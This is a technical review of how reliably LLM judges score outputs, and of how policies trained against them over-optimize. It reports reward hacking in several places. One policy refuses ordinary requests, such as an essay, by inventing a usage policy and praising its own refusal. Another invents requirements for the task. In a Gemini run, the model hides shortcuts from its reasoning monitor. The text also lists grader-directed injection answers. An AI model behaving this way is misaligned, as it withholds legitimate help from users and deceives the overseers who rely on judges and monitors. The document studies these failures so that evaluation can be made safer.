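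Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the research proposals the same score, although its written comments still differed from proposal to proposal. Rewording the prompt partly restored the spread of scores. The same version didn't collapse in this way on 48 code samples, although it was 0.79 standard deviations more lenient than its predecessor. An anchor set of code samples would not have revealed the failure on research proposals, so anchors need to come from the domain where the judge will work. Edited instructions call for the same caution. *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (Ding, Pang and colleagues, 2026) found that rubric edits which preserve a judge's agreement with a benchmark can still shift its preferences on unseen domains.

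Zhang and Yang say the developer can recalibrate if a new version of the judge mainly moves every score up or down. If the new version reorders the items, they recommend re-scoring them or keeping the old judge. If it gives nearly everything the same score, they recommend against using it. They chose the cutoffs that separate these cases after seeing some of the data, but the cutoffs gave sensible diagnoses on two later pairs of hosted judges.

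Recalibration doesn't remove all of a judge's error, even when it suits the change. In Sunkavalli's study, recalibrating on 100 human-marked essays per version removed almost all of the 133-point drop on average. But the typical error on individual essays, averaged over all the judges, only fell from 191 points to 160, because the judges also disagreed with people about which essays were better.

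### Whether newer judges are more accurate

A new version of a model may not judge any better than the last, even though companies present it as an upgrade. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, compared four successive releases of MiniMax (M2, M2.1, M2.5 and M2.7) as judges. On three sets of paired responses, the accuracy of neighbouring releases differed by at most 2.2 points, and none of the nine differences was statistically significant.

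Two judges that are each right on 85% of pairs could disagree on as many as 30% of them, if they never err on the same pair. A developer who replaces one with the other could keep the same overall accuracy but get different errors on a subject or model that matters.

The study also tested judges from another model family, Qwen3, ranging from 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters. The first three rows give accuracy on pairs, and the last gives exact matches with a three-level human label.

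| Dataset | Examples | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 32B | Best judge tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, deliberately misleading pairs | 419 | 46.3% | 67.8% | GLM-5.1, 90.0% |
| PandaLM, general tasks | 894 | 77.9% | 76.9% | MiniMax-M2.7, 85.7% |
| Chatbot Arena, public preferences | 1,997 | 62.5% | 68.8% | mimo-v2-pro, 74.2% |
| Judge's Verdict, technical questions | 200 | 59.5% | 53.0% | GLM-5.1, 68.0% |

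The larger judge was much better on LLMBar, somewhat better on Chatbot Arena and no better on the other two. Most of the LLMBar gain came from moving to 4 billion parameters, which raised accuracy to 61.7%. Developers therefore need to check an upgraded judge on labelled examples of their own work, just as they need to check the first one.

### When human standards change

Frozen labels can go out of date even if the judge never changes. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1.26 million votes on Chatbot Arena, where people compare responses from two unnamed models. They used only pairs of models whose versions stayed fixed between May 2023 and August 2024. In 14 pairs that people judged often in both years, the share of votes calling both responses bad rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Individual voters also became harsher over time, and the rise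 remained after controlling for the prompts' language and difficulty.

A judge that matches labels from 2023 may therefore accept responses that people would now reject. Li's anchor test wouldn't detect this, because neither the labels nor the judge has changed. Labels that record which of two responses is better may stay accurate for longer. In 2024, voters rejected both responses more often over time, but the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend.

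## Why training against a judge can undo its measured reliability

A developer can keep the judge, the subject, the prompts and the labelling standard fixed and still lose the reliability measured on the calibration set, just by training a policy against the judge. The usual argument for this kind of training goes:

1. On the calibration set, the judge's scores agree with human labels.
2. Training raises the judge's score.
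3. Therefore, training raises the quality that people care about.

Relying on a judge's measured reliability when training against it assumes that the judge will also agree with people on the responses the policy gives after training. Nobody can check this in advance, because those responses don't exist when people label the calibration set. This is the invariance premise again, but it is less likely to hold here because training favours whatever the judge scores highly, even where people would disagree.

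*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) says that developers often compare a judge with human ratings before training against it. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) reports a run in which the judge's average score rose on both the training prompts and a separate set of held-out prompts. The rise on the held-out prompts makes it unlikely that the policy had merely memorised good answers. But the same judge scored both sets, so a policy that had learned to exploit the judge would have produced the same rise on both. The researchers had not yet compared the judge with human ratings, and they did not treat its reliability as settled.

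More detailed training logs would not show whether a judge is accepting wrong responses. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves this for an automatic checker that accepts every correct response and possibly some incorrect ones. Training depends only on the checker's verdicts, so the logs are identical whether or not some of the accepted responses are wrong. Finding out requires outside information about which ones are correct. Afrin and Shihab's proof about unlabelled cases uses the same reasoning.

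### How training changes true quality

A simple model of training shows when the hidden premise fails. Let s be the judge's score for a response and q its true quality. Training of strength t multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(t × s) and then divides by a constant, Z, so that the probabilities still add up to 1:

new probability = starting probability × exp(t × s) / Z

If one response scores 0.1 higher than another, its odds relative to the other grow by a factor of 2.7 at t = 10 and about 22,000 at t = 100.

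This formula describes the ideal result of a common kind of training, which rewards the policy for its score and penalises it for moving away from where it started. The penalty usually uses KL divergence, the average of the natural logarithm of how many times likelier each response has become, taken over the trained policy's responses. If every response the policy now gives is twice as likely as before, the divergence is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) starts from the fact that the formula gives the exact optimum when the penalty is the KL divergence divided by t, so a larger t means a weaker penalty. Real training algorithms only approximate this optimum.

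As t increases, each response gains or loses probability according to whether it scores above or below the policy's current average:

rate of change of a response's probability = its probability × (s − average s)

Multiplying by q and adding up over all responses gives the rate at which true quality changes:

rate of change of average q = average of [q × (s − average s)] = covariance of s and q

The averages and the covariance are taken over the current policy's responses. True quality rises as long as the better of these responses tend to get higher scores, and it falls once the worse ones do. Gaikwad (2025) derives the same identity for reweighted prompts instead of reweighted responses in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*.

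Replacing q with s shows that the average judge score changes at a rate equal to the variance of s, which can't be negative. In this model, the judge's score therefore rises whether quality is rising or falling. The second step of the usual argument is thus almost guaranteed to hold and provides little support for the conclusion.

A calibration set drawn from the starting policy measures the covariance between judge score and true quality at t = 0. If that covariance is positive, the first small amount of training improves true quality. But its sign at t = 30 or t = 100 depends on which responses have become common by then.

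Shapira and colleagues also give a version of the identity for the total change since the start. This change equals the covariance, under the starting policy, between q and exp(t × s), divided by Z. In principle, the starting policy's responses are therefore enough to predict the result. But exp(t × s) grows so quickly with the score that a few rare responses with very high scores can determine the sign of the covariance, and a calibration set of ordinary size may contain none of them.

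When each response is simply good or bad, the identity can be written with Youden's J:

rate of change of the share of good responses = share good × share bad × J

Here, J refers to its value on the current policy's outputs. Training helps while J is positive and does harm once it is negative, regardless of its value on the calibration set.

### An example with three kinds of response

The judge in this example accepts or rejects each response, and s is the probability that it accepts. Half the starting policy's responses are poor, nearly half are good, and one in a thousand is worthless because of a flaw the judge never catches.

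| Kind of response | Share at the start | Judge accepts | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49.9% | 90% | 1 |
| Poor | 50.0% | 20% | 0 |
| Flawed | 0.1% | 100% | 0 |

The formula gives the policy at each training strength. True quality is the share of good responses, and the last two columns describe the judge on the policy's current outputs.

| t | Good | Poor | Flawed | Average judge score | Judge accuracy | Youden's J |
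|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.9% | 50.0% | 0.1% | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 99.4% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| 30 | 96.1% | 0.0% | 3.9% | 0.90 | 0.87 | −0.10 |
| 62 | 50.3% | 0.0% | 49.7% | 0.95 | 0.45 | −0.10 |
| 100 | 2.2% | 0.0% | 97.8% | 1.00 | 0.02 | −0.10 |

Good responses outscore poor ones by 0.7, so the poor ones are almost gone by t = 10. Flawed responses outscore good ones by only 0.1, so they displace the good ones much more slowly. They start out 499 times rarer than good responses and become as common at about t = 62. True quality peaks just after t = 10, when 0.5% of responses are flawed.

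At t = 10 the judge is right 90% of the time, up from 85%, because the poor responses, on which it made most of its mistakes, have gone. But J has dropped from 0.70 to 0.01, since most of the remaining bad responses are flawed ones that the judge accepts. A developer who labelled 500 fresh responses would see the higher accuracy and might reasonably conclude that the hidden premise still held, because the sample would contain only about three bad responses, too few to measure specificity.

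Training up to t = 10 was worth doing, since it doubled the share of good responses. But the audit gives the developer no reason to stop there. The original calibration set probably gives no warning either, because a set of 200 responses from the starting policy has an 82% chance of containing no flawed ones.

As before, an average score above the judge's original sensitivity, here 0.90, means that its error rates have changed, and checking for this requires no new labels. In this example, the average passes 0.90 when quality peaks. In practice this would be weak evidence of trouble, because the good responses might also have become clearer and easier for the judge to accept.

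The outcome depends on the flawed responses scoring higher than the good ones. If the judge accepted 89% of the flawed responses instead of 100%, good responses would outscore them and true quality would never fall. The outcome also depends on how often the policy produces flawed responses, because real training works from samples. If the policy gives eight responses to each prompt, only about one prompt in 125 will produce a flawed response at the start, and a short run might reinforce very few of them.

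Moya and colleagues reach a similar result without the reweighting formula, by tracking how training changes the policy's parameters. In their setting, the share of correct responses is the share the judge accepts multiplied by the fraction of those that are correct. If acceptance rises from 60% to 70% while the fraction of accepted responses that are wrong rises from 10% to 25%, the share of correct responses falls from 54% to 52.5%. They also find that accepted errors can reinforce themselves, because the pressure towards them grows with their share of accepted responses. What the policy learns from correct responses can counteract this.

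### Why a small average error is not enough

Developers might hope to avoid this with a judge whose average error is small enough. Dandapanthula and colleagues prove a bound that shows what else matters. They define regret as the shortfall of the policy trained against the judge compared with the one that would result from training against people, after subtracting the distance penalty from both. In the notation used here:

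regret ≤ (t / 2) × coverage × error

The error is the variance of the difference between the judge's score and true quality, measured on the distribution that supplied the labelled responses. The coverage factor is the most that training could multiply the probability of any response, relative to that distribution. The proof also counts the ideal policy and the policies in between. In the example, flawed responses go from 0.1% of outputs to 97.8% by t = 100, so the coverage factor is at least 978, and even a very small error allows a large loss.

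A loose bound doesn't prove that the loss will happen, so they also construct a case where it does. The judge correctly scores good responses 0, but it gives bad responses, which deserve −1, a small positive score. If that score is 0.1 and one in a thousand of the starting policy's responses is bad, the judge's mean squared error is only 0.0012. Bad responses still make up about half of the policy's outputs by t = 69. If bad responses are a thousand times rarer at the start, the mean squared error is also a thousand times smaller, but they still reach about half of the outputs by t = 138.

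No average error on the starting policy's responses is low enough to make a judge safe at every strength of training. Rarer errors delay the point where quality falls, and a developer who trains lightly may never reach it.

Dandapanthula and colleagues also applied the formula to a real model's probabilities. Qwen3.8-27B answered trivia questions after the user had stated a wrong belief, with only the correct answer and the user's answer allowed. It was wrong 3.1% of the time. Reweighting its answers at t = 4 by the scores of a judge that rewarded agreement with the user raised the error rate to 37.7%. The researchers deliberately biased the judge and calculated the effect instead of training the model, so their result shows how quickly a known flaw can increase errors but not how common such flaws are.

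Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, estimated how often optimising an imperfect reward eventually lowers the true reward. They generated many small simulated environments, such as grids in which an agent moves between squares, and paired each true reward with imperfect versions of it. In 19.3% of their experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as optimisation increased. That proportion depends on how they generated the rewards, so it can't be applied to AI judges, but it suggests that such falls are neither rare nor inevitable.

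### The history of reward-model over-optimization

Over-optimization is further training that raises the judge's score while true quality falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the measurements that most later work builds on, though it studied reward models rather than prompted AI judges. Because human labels were too expensive, the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to choose the better response in each pair. They trained smaller reward models (3 million to 3 billion parameters) on 90,000 pairs to predict its choices. They then optimized a policy against a small reward model and tracked the large one's score, which they called the gold reward.

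They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, and the other was best-of-n sampling, which takes n responses from the unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest score. In both cases the gold reward rose and then fell while the small model's score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two formulas fitted the curves:

best-of-n: gold reward = d × (α − β × d)

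reinforcement learning: gold reward = d × (α − β × ln d)

The constant α describes the early gains, and β describes how quickly errors erode them. In the best-of-n formula, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. In the reinforcement learning formula, the gains disappear at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it in a new experiment with n up to 60,000.

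Larger reward models and more labelled pairs raised the gold reward and reduced the decline. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 pairs barely beat chance. A larger policy gained less from training, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same distance.

Gao and colleagues point out that random noise can't explain the fall. If a score is true quality plus independent noise of equal variance, half of each increase in the score is real improvement, so quality keeps rising. The covariance identity gives the same result. Reweighting by such a score keeps quality and noise independent, so the covariance of score and quality is just the variance of quality, which is never negative. For quality to fall, the judge's errors have to favour worse responses. Gao and colleagues think this happens mostly when training pushes responses outside the range on which the reward model learned. For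 example, longer answers might usually be better in the training data, and the reward model might keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

These experiments can't show how far a policy would drift from what people want, because the gold reward was a model's score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later extended the basic pattern to methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, with no separate reward model. It measured quality by win rates, with GPT-4 as the judge. The reinforcement learning formula still fitted, and its typical error was half that of a quadratic curve.

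The initial rise in quality seems less dependable. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small policies on mathematics problems against AI judges. Acceptance by the judges rose in every setting where Wang recorded it, but accuracy on held-out problems stayed roughly flat or fell.

### Whether a distance penalty prevents the problem

The usual remedy is to keep the policy close to where it started, where the judge's measured reliability applies. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls a KL penalty the most common solution for reward models. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), a policy trained against an ordinary reward model did much better with a KL penalty than without one.

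In the three-kinds example, the penalty works by limiting t. Each row of this table shows how far the policy has moved. The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio of new to old probability, rather than the ratio's logarithm, and subtracts 1.

| t | Good responses | KL divergence (nats) | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.4% | 0.69 | 1.0 |
| 30 | 96.1% | 0.77 | 2.3 |
| 62 | 50.3% | 3.09 | 246 |
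| 100 | 2.2% | 6.66 | 955 |

Capping the KL divergence at 1 nat would leave about 90% of responses good and 10% flawed, much better than at the start. Capping it at 3 nats would leave the policy hardly better than it began. A tight enough cap therefore prevents the collapse, but the right cap depends on how rare the flaw is and how much the judge overrates it, and it may not be possible to estimate either from the calibration set.

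Gao and colleagues found that the penalty acted like stopping training early. When they varied its strength, the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved, so the penalty changed how far the policy moved but not the gold reward it reached at a given distance. They caution that this result could be sensitive to training settings. *Gradient Regularization* notes that the penalty also limits how much the policy can learn from correct scores.

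KL divergence does give a guarantee that holds for any flaw. Moya and colleagues show that the probability of accepted errors can't change by more than the square root of half the divergence. To guarantee a change of at most 10 percentage points, the divergence must stay below 0.02 nats. Above 2 nats, the bound exceeds 100 percentage points and rules nothing out. Best-of-8 sampling moves a policy by 1.2 nats, so the bound is too loose for most useful training. A flaw can also become much more common at a small divergence. Raising it from 0.1% of responses to 10%, while the other responses keep their relative frequencies, takes only 0.37 nats. The penalty limits how much the policy changes but doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones.

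The type of error also matters. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if errors are independent of quality and extreme ones are rare enough, weakening the KL penalty can raise true quality without limit. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme ones are too common, the guarantee fails. For example, a policy could raise its average score by 10 by giving a response with an erroneous score of a million once in 100,000 attempts, while barely changing its KL divergence or its usefulness.

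The two reward models they tested appeared not to have heavy tails. An AI judge that accepts or rejects, or scores from 0 to 10, can't give extremely high scores, so this failure shouldn't arise. But Kwa and colleagues say the independence assumption seems to be violated in practice. In the three-kinds example, where it is violated, training ruins the policy even though scores stay between 0 and 1, because the judge's largest error is on worthless responses.

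With more human labels, a policy can usefully move further from its starting point, but this distance grows slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated Gao and colleagues' design with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and up to 300,000 labelled pairs. The best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the KL divergence or of the logarithm of the number of pairs, whichever was smaller. The useful distance therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of pairs, so doubling it means squaring that number, for example from 1,000 to a million. The experiments tested best-of-n sampling and direct reweighting instead of reinforcement learning, and used the labels to train a reward model, so the law may not apply to a prompted judge that people have only checked against labels.

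A different measure of distance can help. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) derives a minimum gain in true quality from the correlation, r, between the judge's score and true quality under the starting policy:

gain in quality ≥ (1/r) × [gain in score − √((1 − r²) × chi-squared divergence)]

Both gains are in standard deviations under the starting policy. In the table, chi-squared divergence rises about a hundredfold between t = 30 and t = 62, while KL divergence only quadruples, so a chi-squared penalty increases much more than a KL penalty when training concentrates on rare responses. With the example's correlation of 0.997, the formula guarantees that at least 95% of responses are good at t = 30, but it guarantees almost no improvement over the starting policy at t = 62. These guarantees are close to what actually happens.

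However, the formula has to use the true correlation, and its warning depends entirely on that correlation being 0.003 below 1, which is due only to the flawed responses. A calibration set without any flawed responses would contain only good responses scored at 0.9 and poor ones scored at 0.2, so the estimated correlation would be exactly 1. The distance term would then drop out of the formula, and the guarantee would never weaken, however far the policy moved.

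## What happened when policies were trained against validated judges

The example with three kinds of response was built to go wrong, using a judge whose errors were known in advance. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran the equivalent experiment with real models in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They built a series of judges, measured how well each agreed with a stronger model on held-out examples, and then trained policies against them. The agreement figures predicted the results of training poorly.

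### How the judges were built and checked

The experiment follows the design of Gao and colleagues, in which a stronger model replaces human labellers. This reference judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model. It scored each response from 0 to 9 in whole numbers, prioritising faithfulness to the user's instruction, then qualities such as helpfulness and accuracy.

The researchers trained smaller judges, Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, on the reference judge's scores for about 164,000 responses. All the responses came from a pool of other models, not from the policies the researchers later trained.

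The judges were of two types. A non-reasoning judge outputs a score straight away, while a reasoning judge writes out its thinking first. The reasoning judges went through two stages of training. In the first, called distillation, they learned to reproduce the reference judge's written reasoning as well as its scores. In the second, reinforcement learning rewarded them for landing close to the reference score:

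reward = 1 − (judge's score − reference score)² / 81

A judge that missed by three points earned 0.89, and one that gave an invalid score earned −1. The second stage mostly fixed formatting, cutting the share of malformed outputs from 5–10% to under 1%.

Liu and colleagues then measured each judge's agreement with the reference judge on 738 held-out examples, using Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100. Alpha compares the disagreement between two raters, here their average squared difference in score, with the disagreement expected by chance:

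alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / chance disagreement

A result of 88 therefore means that the squared differences were 12% as large as chance would produce, not that 88% of the scores were identical.

The policies started from three small models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B. The training prompts were about 117,000 user requests that were not used to build the judges. The policy generated eight responses to each prompt, and the reward for each response was the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each score. For example, if the judge assigned 60% probability to an 8 and 40% to a 9, the reward was 8.4. This leaves fewer ties than whole-number scores would. Training lasted up to 1,200 steps, or about five days. During training, both the training judge and the reference judge scored each policy's responses to 1,000 held-out prompts.

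### Agreement against outcome

Every policy trained against a non-reasoning judge over-optimized. Most of them eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from the judge they trained against, while their scores from the reference judge fell. Policies trained against the main reasoning judges, which had 4 and 8 billion parameters, kept improving their scores from the reference judge until the end of training.

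The table lists the judges in order of agreement. The last column describes the policies' results according to the reference judge.

| Judge | Agreement | Outcome of training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning, given a rubric for each prompt | 89.72 | Over-optimization |
| 8B, long reasoning | 89.34 | Scores kept rising |
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.82 | Severe over-optimization |
| 8B, medium reasoning | 85.99 | Between the long and short versions |
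| 8B, reasoning, no distillation | 85.99 | Over-optimization |
| 4B, long reasoning | 85.94 | Scores kept rising |
| 4B, reasoning, no distillation | 85.10 | Over-optimization |
| 8B, short reasoning | 79.88 | Over-optimization, worse than with medium reasoning |

Choosing the judge with the highest agreement would have led to over-optimization. Using agreement to choose between the 14B non-reasoning judge and the 4B reasoning judge would also have led a developer to the wrong one. The two 4B judges differ in agreement by less than a point, which is probably within the noise of a 738-example test, yet training against them had opposite results.

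Agreement had some predictive value. The judge with the lowest agreement did badly, and among the three 8B judges that differed only in the length of their reasoning, higher agreement went with better policies. Training against an untuned Qwen3 4B produced very little improvement, while training against the fine-tuned 4B reasoning judge produced a lot. Low agreement is therefore a good reason to reject a judge, but a developer can't tell from agreement in the high 80s whether training against the judge will work.

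This is roughly what we would expect from the covariance identity, since agreement on ordinary responses is mainly evidence about the first steps of training. The 738 held-out examples came from the same pool of other models as the judges' training data. By step 1,000 the policies produced responses quite unlike anything from that pool.

Liu and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment with judges that compare two responses. The non-reasoning judge matched the reference judge on 90.0% of held-out pairs, and the reasoning judge matched it on 94.8%. According to the reference judge, training against the non-reasoning judge led to severe over-optimization, while training against the reasoning judge didn't. The judge with higher agreement was the safer one to train against in this case, but few developers would guess that a judge with 90% agreement was unsafe.

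### Judge size, reasoning and the distance penalty

Using a larger non-reasoning judge raised the policy's peak and delayed the decline that followed. Gao and colleagues had found much the same with reward models. But no judge size tested, up to 14 billion parameters, prevented the decline, so a larger judge allows more useful training only if the developer stops in time.

A judge's reasoning helped more than its size, but only when the reasoning was long enough. The short, medium and long versions of the 8B judge wrote an average of 43, 200 and 982 tokens (word fragments) before scoring. Policies trained against the short version reached high scores from their own judge sooner and over-optimized more severely. The smallest reasoning judge, at 1.7 billion parameters, also led to a decline, though a milder one than its non-reasoning counterpart. Long reasoning also takes a lot of compute,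 because the judge has to grade every response that the policy samples. Liu and colleagues used as many machines to run the reasoning judges as to train the policy.

The judges' reasoning also had to be distilled from the reference judge. When the researchers trained the 4B and 8B judges by reinforcement learning alone, the policies over-optimized as they had with non-reasoning judges. The researchers also tried having the reference judge write a rubric for each prompt. The rubrics raised the untuned 14B judge's agreement from 41.73 to 60.90, and the fine-tuned version reached 89.72, the highest in the table, but the policies still over-optimized.

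Liu and colleagues also tested a KL penalty with the 14B non-reasoning judge and the Llama policy, comparing no penalty with weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. According to the reference judge's scores, the policy over-optimized in a similar pattern at every weight, in line with Gao and colleagues' results. A much heavier penalty might still have prevented this, but it would also have prevented most of the improvement.

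### What the highest-scoring policies had learned

The Llama policy trained against the 4B reasoning judge had stopped doing what users asked, even though these figures make a distilled judge with long reasoning look like a solution. It refused ordinary requests by inventing a usage policy that forbade exactly what the user wanted, and it added a note assessing its own refusal as correct. In the example Liu and colleagues print, the user had asked for a 350-word essay on habits that lead to success. The strategy appeared consistently in the 100 or so outputs they inspected.

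The reference judge scored these refusals highly. In its written reasoning on the essay request, it accepted the invented policy as genuine, concluded that the refusal was right, stated that the response contained nothing adversarial and gave it a 9. Liu and colleagues had seen similar tricks in preliminary runs, so the judge's prompt already told it to check for content crafted to win a high score and to treat any such response as very poor. They then changed the prompt's format and content and added rules aimed at this specific pattern, but the reference judge still failed to detect it.

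A second judge, GPT-4.1, failed in the same way on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark on which the judge compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. Arena-Hard's prompts, judge and pairwise format all differ from those used in training. The table gives the benchmark's style-adjusted scores, where 50 means level with the baseline. The other models are leading ones from the first half of 2025.

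| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained against the pairwise 8B reasoning judge | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained against the pointwise 4B reasoning judge | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2% | 48.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.6% | 60.6% |

An 8-billion-parameter model that had learned to refuse writing tasks scored higher on creative writing than DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5. GPT-4.1, as the judge, also rated the model's answers well above its own.

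The much lower score on hard prompts may be related to the benchmark's instructions, which, unlike the creative-writing instructions, tell the judge to write its own answer before comparing the two responses. This step did not prevent the policy trained with the pairwise judge from misleading GPT-4.1. That policy attempted the task, but it also added invented requirements to its response and then met them. In the judgment that the paper prints, GPT-4.1 mistook these for the user's requirements, wrote an answer that followed them, and marked down the other model for ignoring them.

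It is unclear how general the behaviour is. All the outputs printed in the paper come from Llama policies, and the policies trained from the two Qwen models didn't do as well on Arena-Hard. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the different starting models. Still, one success in three attempts would cause trouble for a developer who picks the policy with the best score.

### Why a stronger model cannot replace the human audit

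The reference judge was useful for part of this experiment because it showed the decline in policies trained against non-reasoning judges, judges trained without distillation and the judge with rubrics. In each case, the policy had learned to exploit errors that the training judge made and the reference judge didn't.

The distilled judges differed because they had learned to reason like the reference judge, and they probably picked up its blind spots too. A policy that exploited one would score well with both. Liu and colleagues interpret the distillation result as a sign that supervising a judge's reasoning makes the judge more effective. That may be partly true, since the distilled judges also agreed better with the reference judge on ordinary responses. But the refusals suggest that the reference judge's scores rose mainly because it made the same mistake the policy was exploiting in the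 distilled judges. If so, an audit detects less when the training judge closely resembles the model doing the audit.

GPT-4.1 had no part in training the judges, which makes its failure more worrying. But it and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI, so they may share weaknesses that another company's model would lack, which the paper doesn't test. Newer judges might also judge these particular refusals correctly, but a developer can't know which tricks a new judge will miss until a policy has found one and a person has recognised it.

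An audit by a stronger model is more reliable when it shows a problem than when it shows none. If the stronger model's scores fall while the training judge's scores rise, something has very likely gone wrong, and the developer has found out without paying anyone to label responses. If both rise, the policy may have improved or may have learned to fool both models, and people have to label responses to find out which. In this case very few labels were needed, because anyone who read a handful of the final outputs would have seen that the policy was refusing to write essays. Subtler failures, such as a plausible invented source, would take more labels and more expert labellers.

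The same caution applies to any experiment in which a reference judge's score never declines, unless somebody has also read the responses.

The timing of an audit also matters. With the reasoning judges, the reference judge's scores climbed slowly at first, then rose sharply starting somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000. Liu and colleagues think the policies had probably found an effective strategy by then, after enough exploration. A human audit at step 600 could therefore have correctly passed the policies, because most of their outputs may well have been normal at that point.

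The paper doesn't report how common the refusals were at each step, but if they were still rare at step 600, a small audit sample would probably have contained none. At the pace of these runs, steps 700 to 1,000 took about 30 hours. But the jump was visible in the reference scores, and a sudden improvement of that size in a small model is a good reason to stop and read its outputs.

### A penalty applied to written reasoning

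Google has reported a related failure involving a different signal, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Developers read this reasoning to check whether a model is taking shortcuts, meaning ways of earning the reward without doing the task properly. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well.

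According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, language associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the run, while features of its solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the beginning to 36.4% by the end.

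A developer who tracked only the reasoning would have concluded that the penalty was working. A monitor that rejected every response whose reasoning admitted to a shortcut would have caught 88.8% of the shortcuts at the start of the run and 63.6% at the end. If the features in the solutions are a fair measure of how many shortcuts there were, the number that the reasoning did not admit to roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 = 4.1).

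The penalty was the likely cause, because mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning. This was a small run that didn't feed into any production model, so the numbers may differ at full scale. Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning, and Dragan and Popa give the run as an example of why. The reasoning is useful as a warning sign only if it is kept out of the reward, and an AI judge's scores can't be kept out when they are the reward.

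## Predicting which judge errors a policy will find

Most judges make many kinds of mistake, and a policy trained against a judge doesn't exploit them all. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the Llama policy converged on inventing a rule that forbade whatever the user had asked for. A developer who could predict which mistakes a policy will exploit could fix them in the judge before training, or at least know what to look for in the outputs. Predicting this requires information about the policy as well as the judge.

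### Acceptance, production and exposure

Training can reinforce a flawed pattern only if the policy produces it and the judge accepts it. The production rate is how often the policy's responses contain the pattern. The false-acceptance rate is how often the judge accepts responses that contain it, or 1 minus the judge's specificity on such responses. The product of the two rates, called exposure, is the share of all responses that contain the pattern and still earn the reward.

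Suppose a policy generates 256 responses per training step. Occasionally it claims that an expert has already approved its answer, and this nearly always misleads the judge. The policy gives vague answers much more often, but the judge rejects most of them.

| Flawed pattern | Judge accepts | Policy produces | Exposure | Rewarded responses per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed approval | 90% | 1 in 2,000 | 0.045% | 0.12 |
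| Vague answer | 30% | 1 in 100 | 0.30% | 0.77 |

At these rates, the policy would collect about 77 undeserved rewards for vague answers in 100 steps and about 12 for claimed approvals. Fixing the judge's error on claimed approvals would therefore remove only 13% of the undeserved rewards, even though it would look like the worse error in a test of the judge alone.

### Testing exposure before training

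In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested whether exposure predicts which pattern a policy exploits first. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems with whole-number answers, using seven open models as judges. Each judge compared the policy's answer with the correct one, an easier task than most AI judges have.

One study tested 14 known families of degenerate answer, most of them taken from *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025). Examples include stray symbols, bare claims of correctness, fake system messages and instructions addressed to the grader. The study measured false acceptance by showing each judge one fixed example from each family on 471 problems. A judge with only 0.5 billion parameters, built for checking answers, accepted each example on at most 0.4% of problems. The largest judge, with 35 billion parameters, accepted a single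 punctuation mark as the correct answer on 85% of problems but accepted almost none of the other examples.

Production rates were harder to study because the policy hardly ever gave such answers. Before training, only 19 of its 174,760 responses fell into any of the 14 families. Lyu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of them with degenerate ones. They made three starting policies this way. Each family made up 0.3% of the examples for one policy, 1.2% for another and 4% for the third, so the same judge faced policies that differed in how often they gave the answers it was weak on. They then sampled each starting policy 4,000 times on each set of problems to measure the rates it had actually learned.

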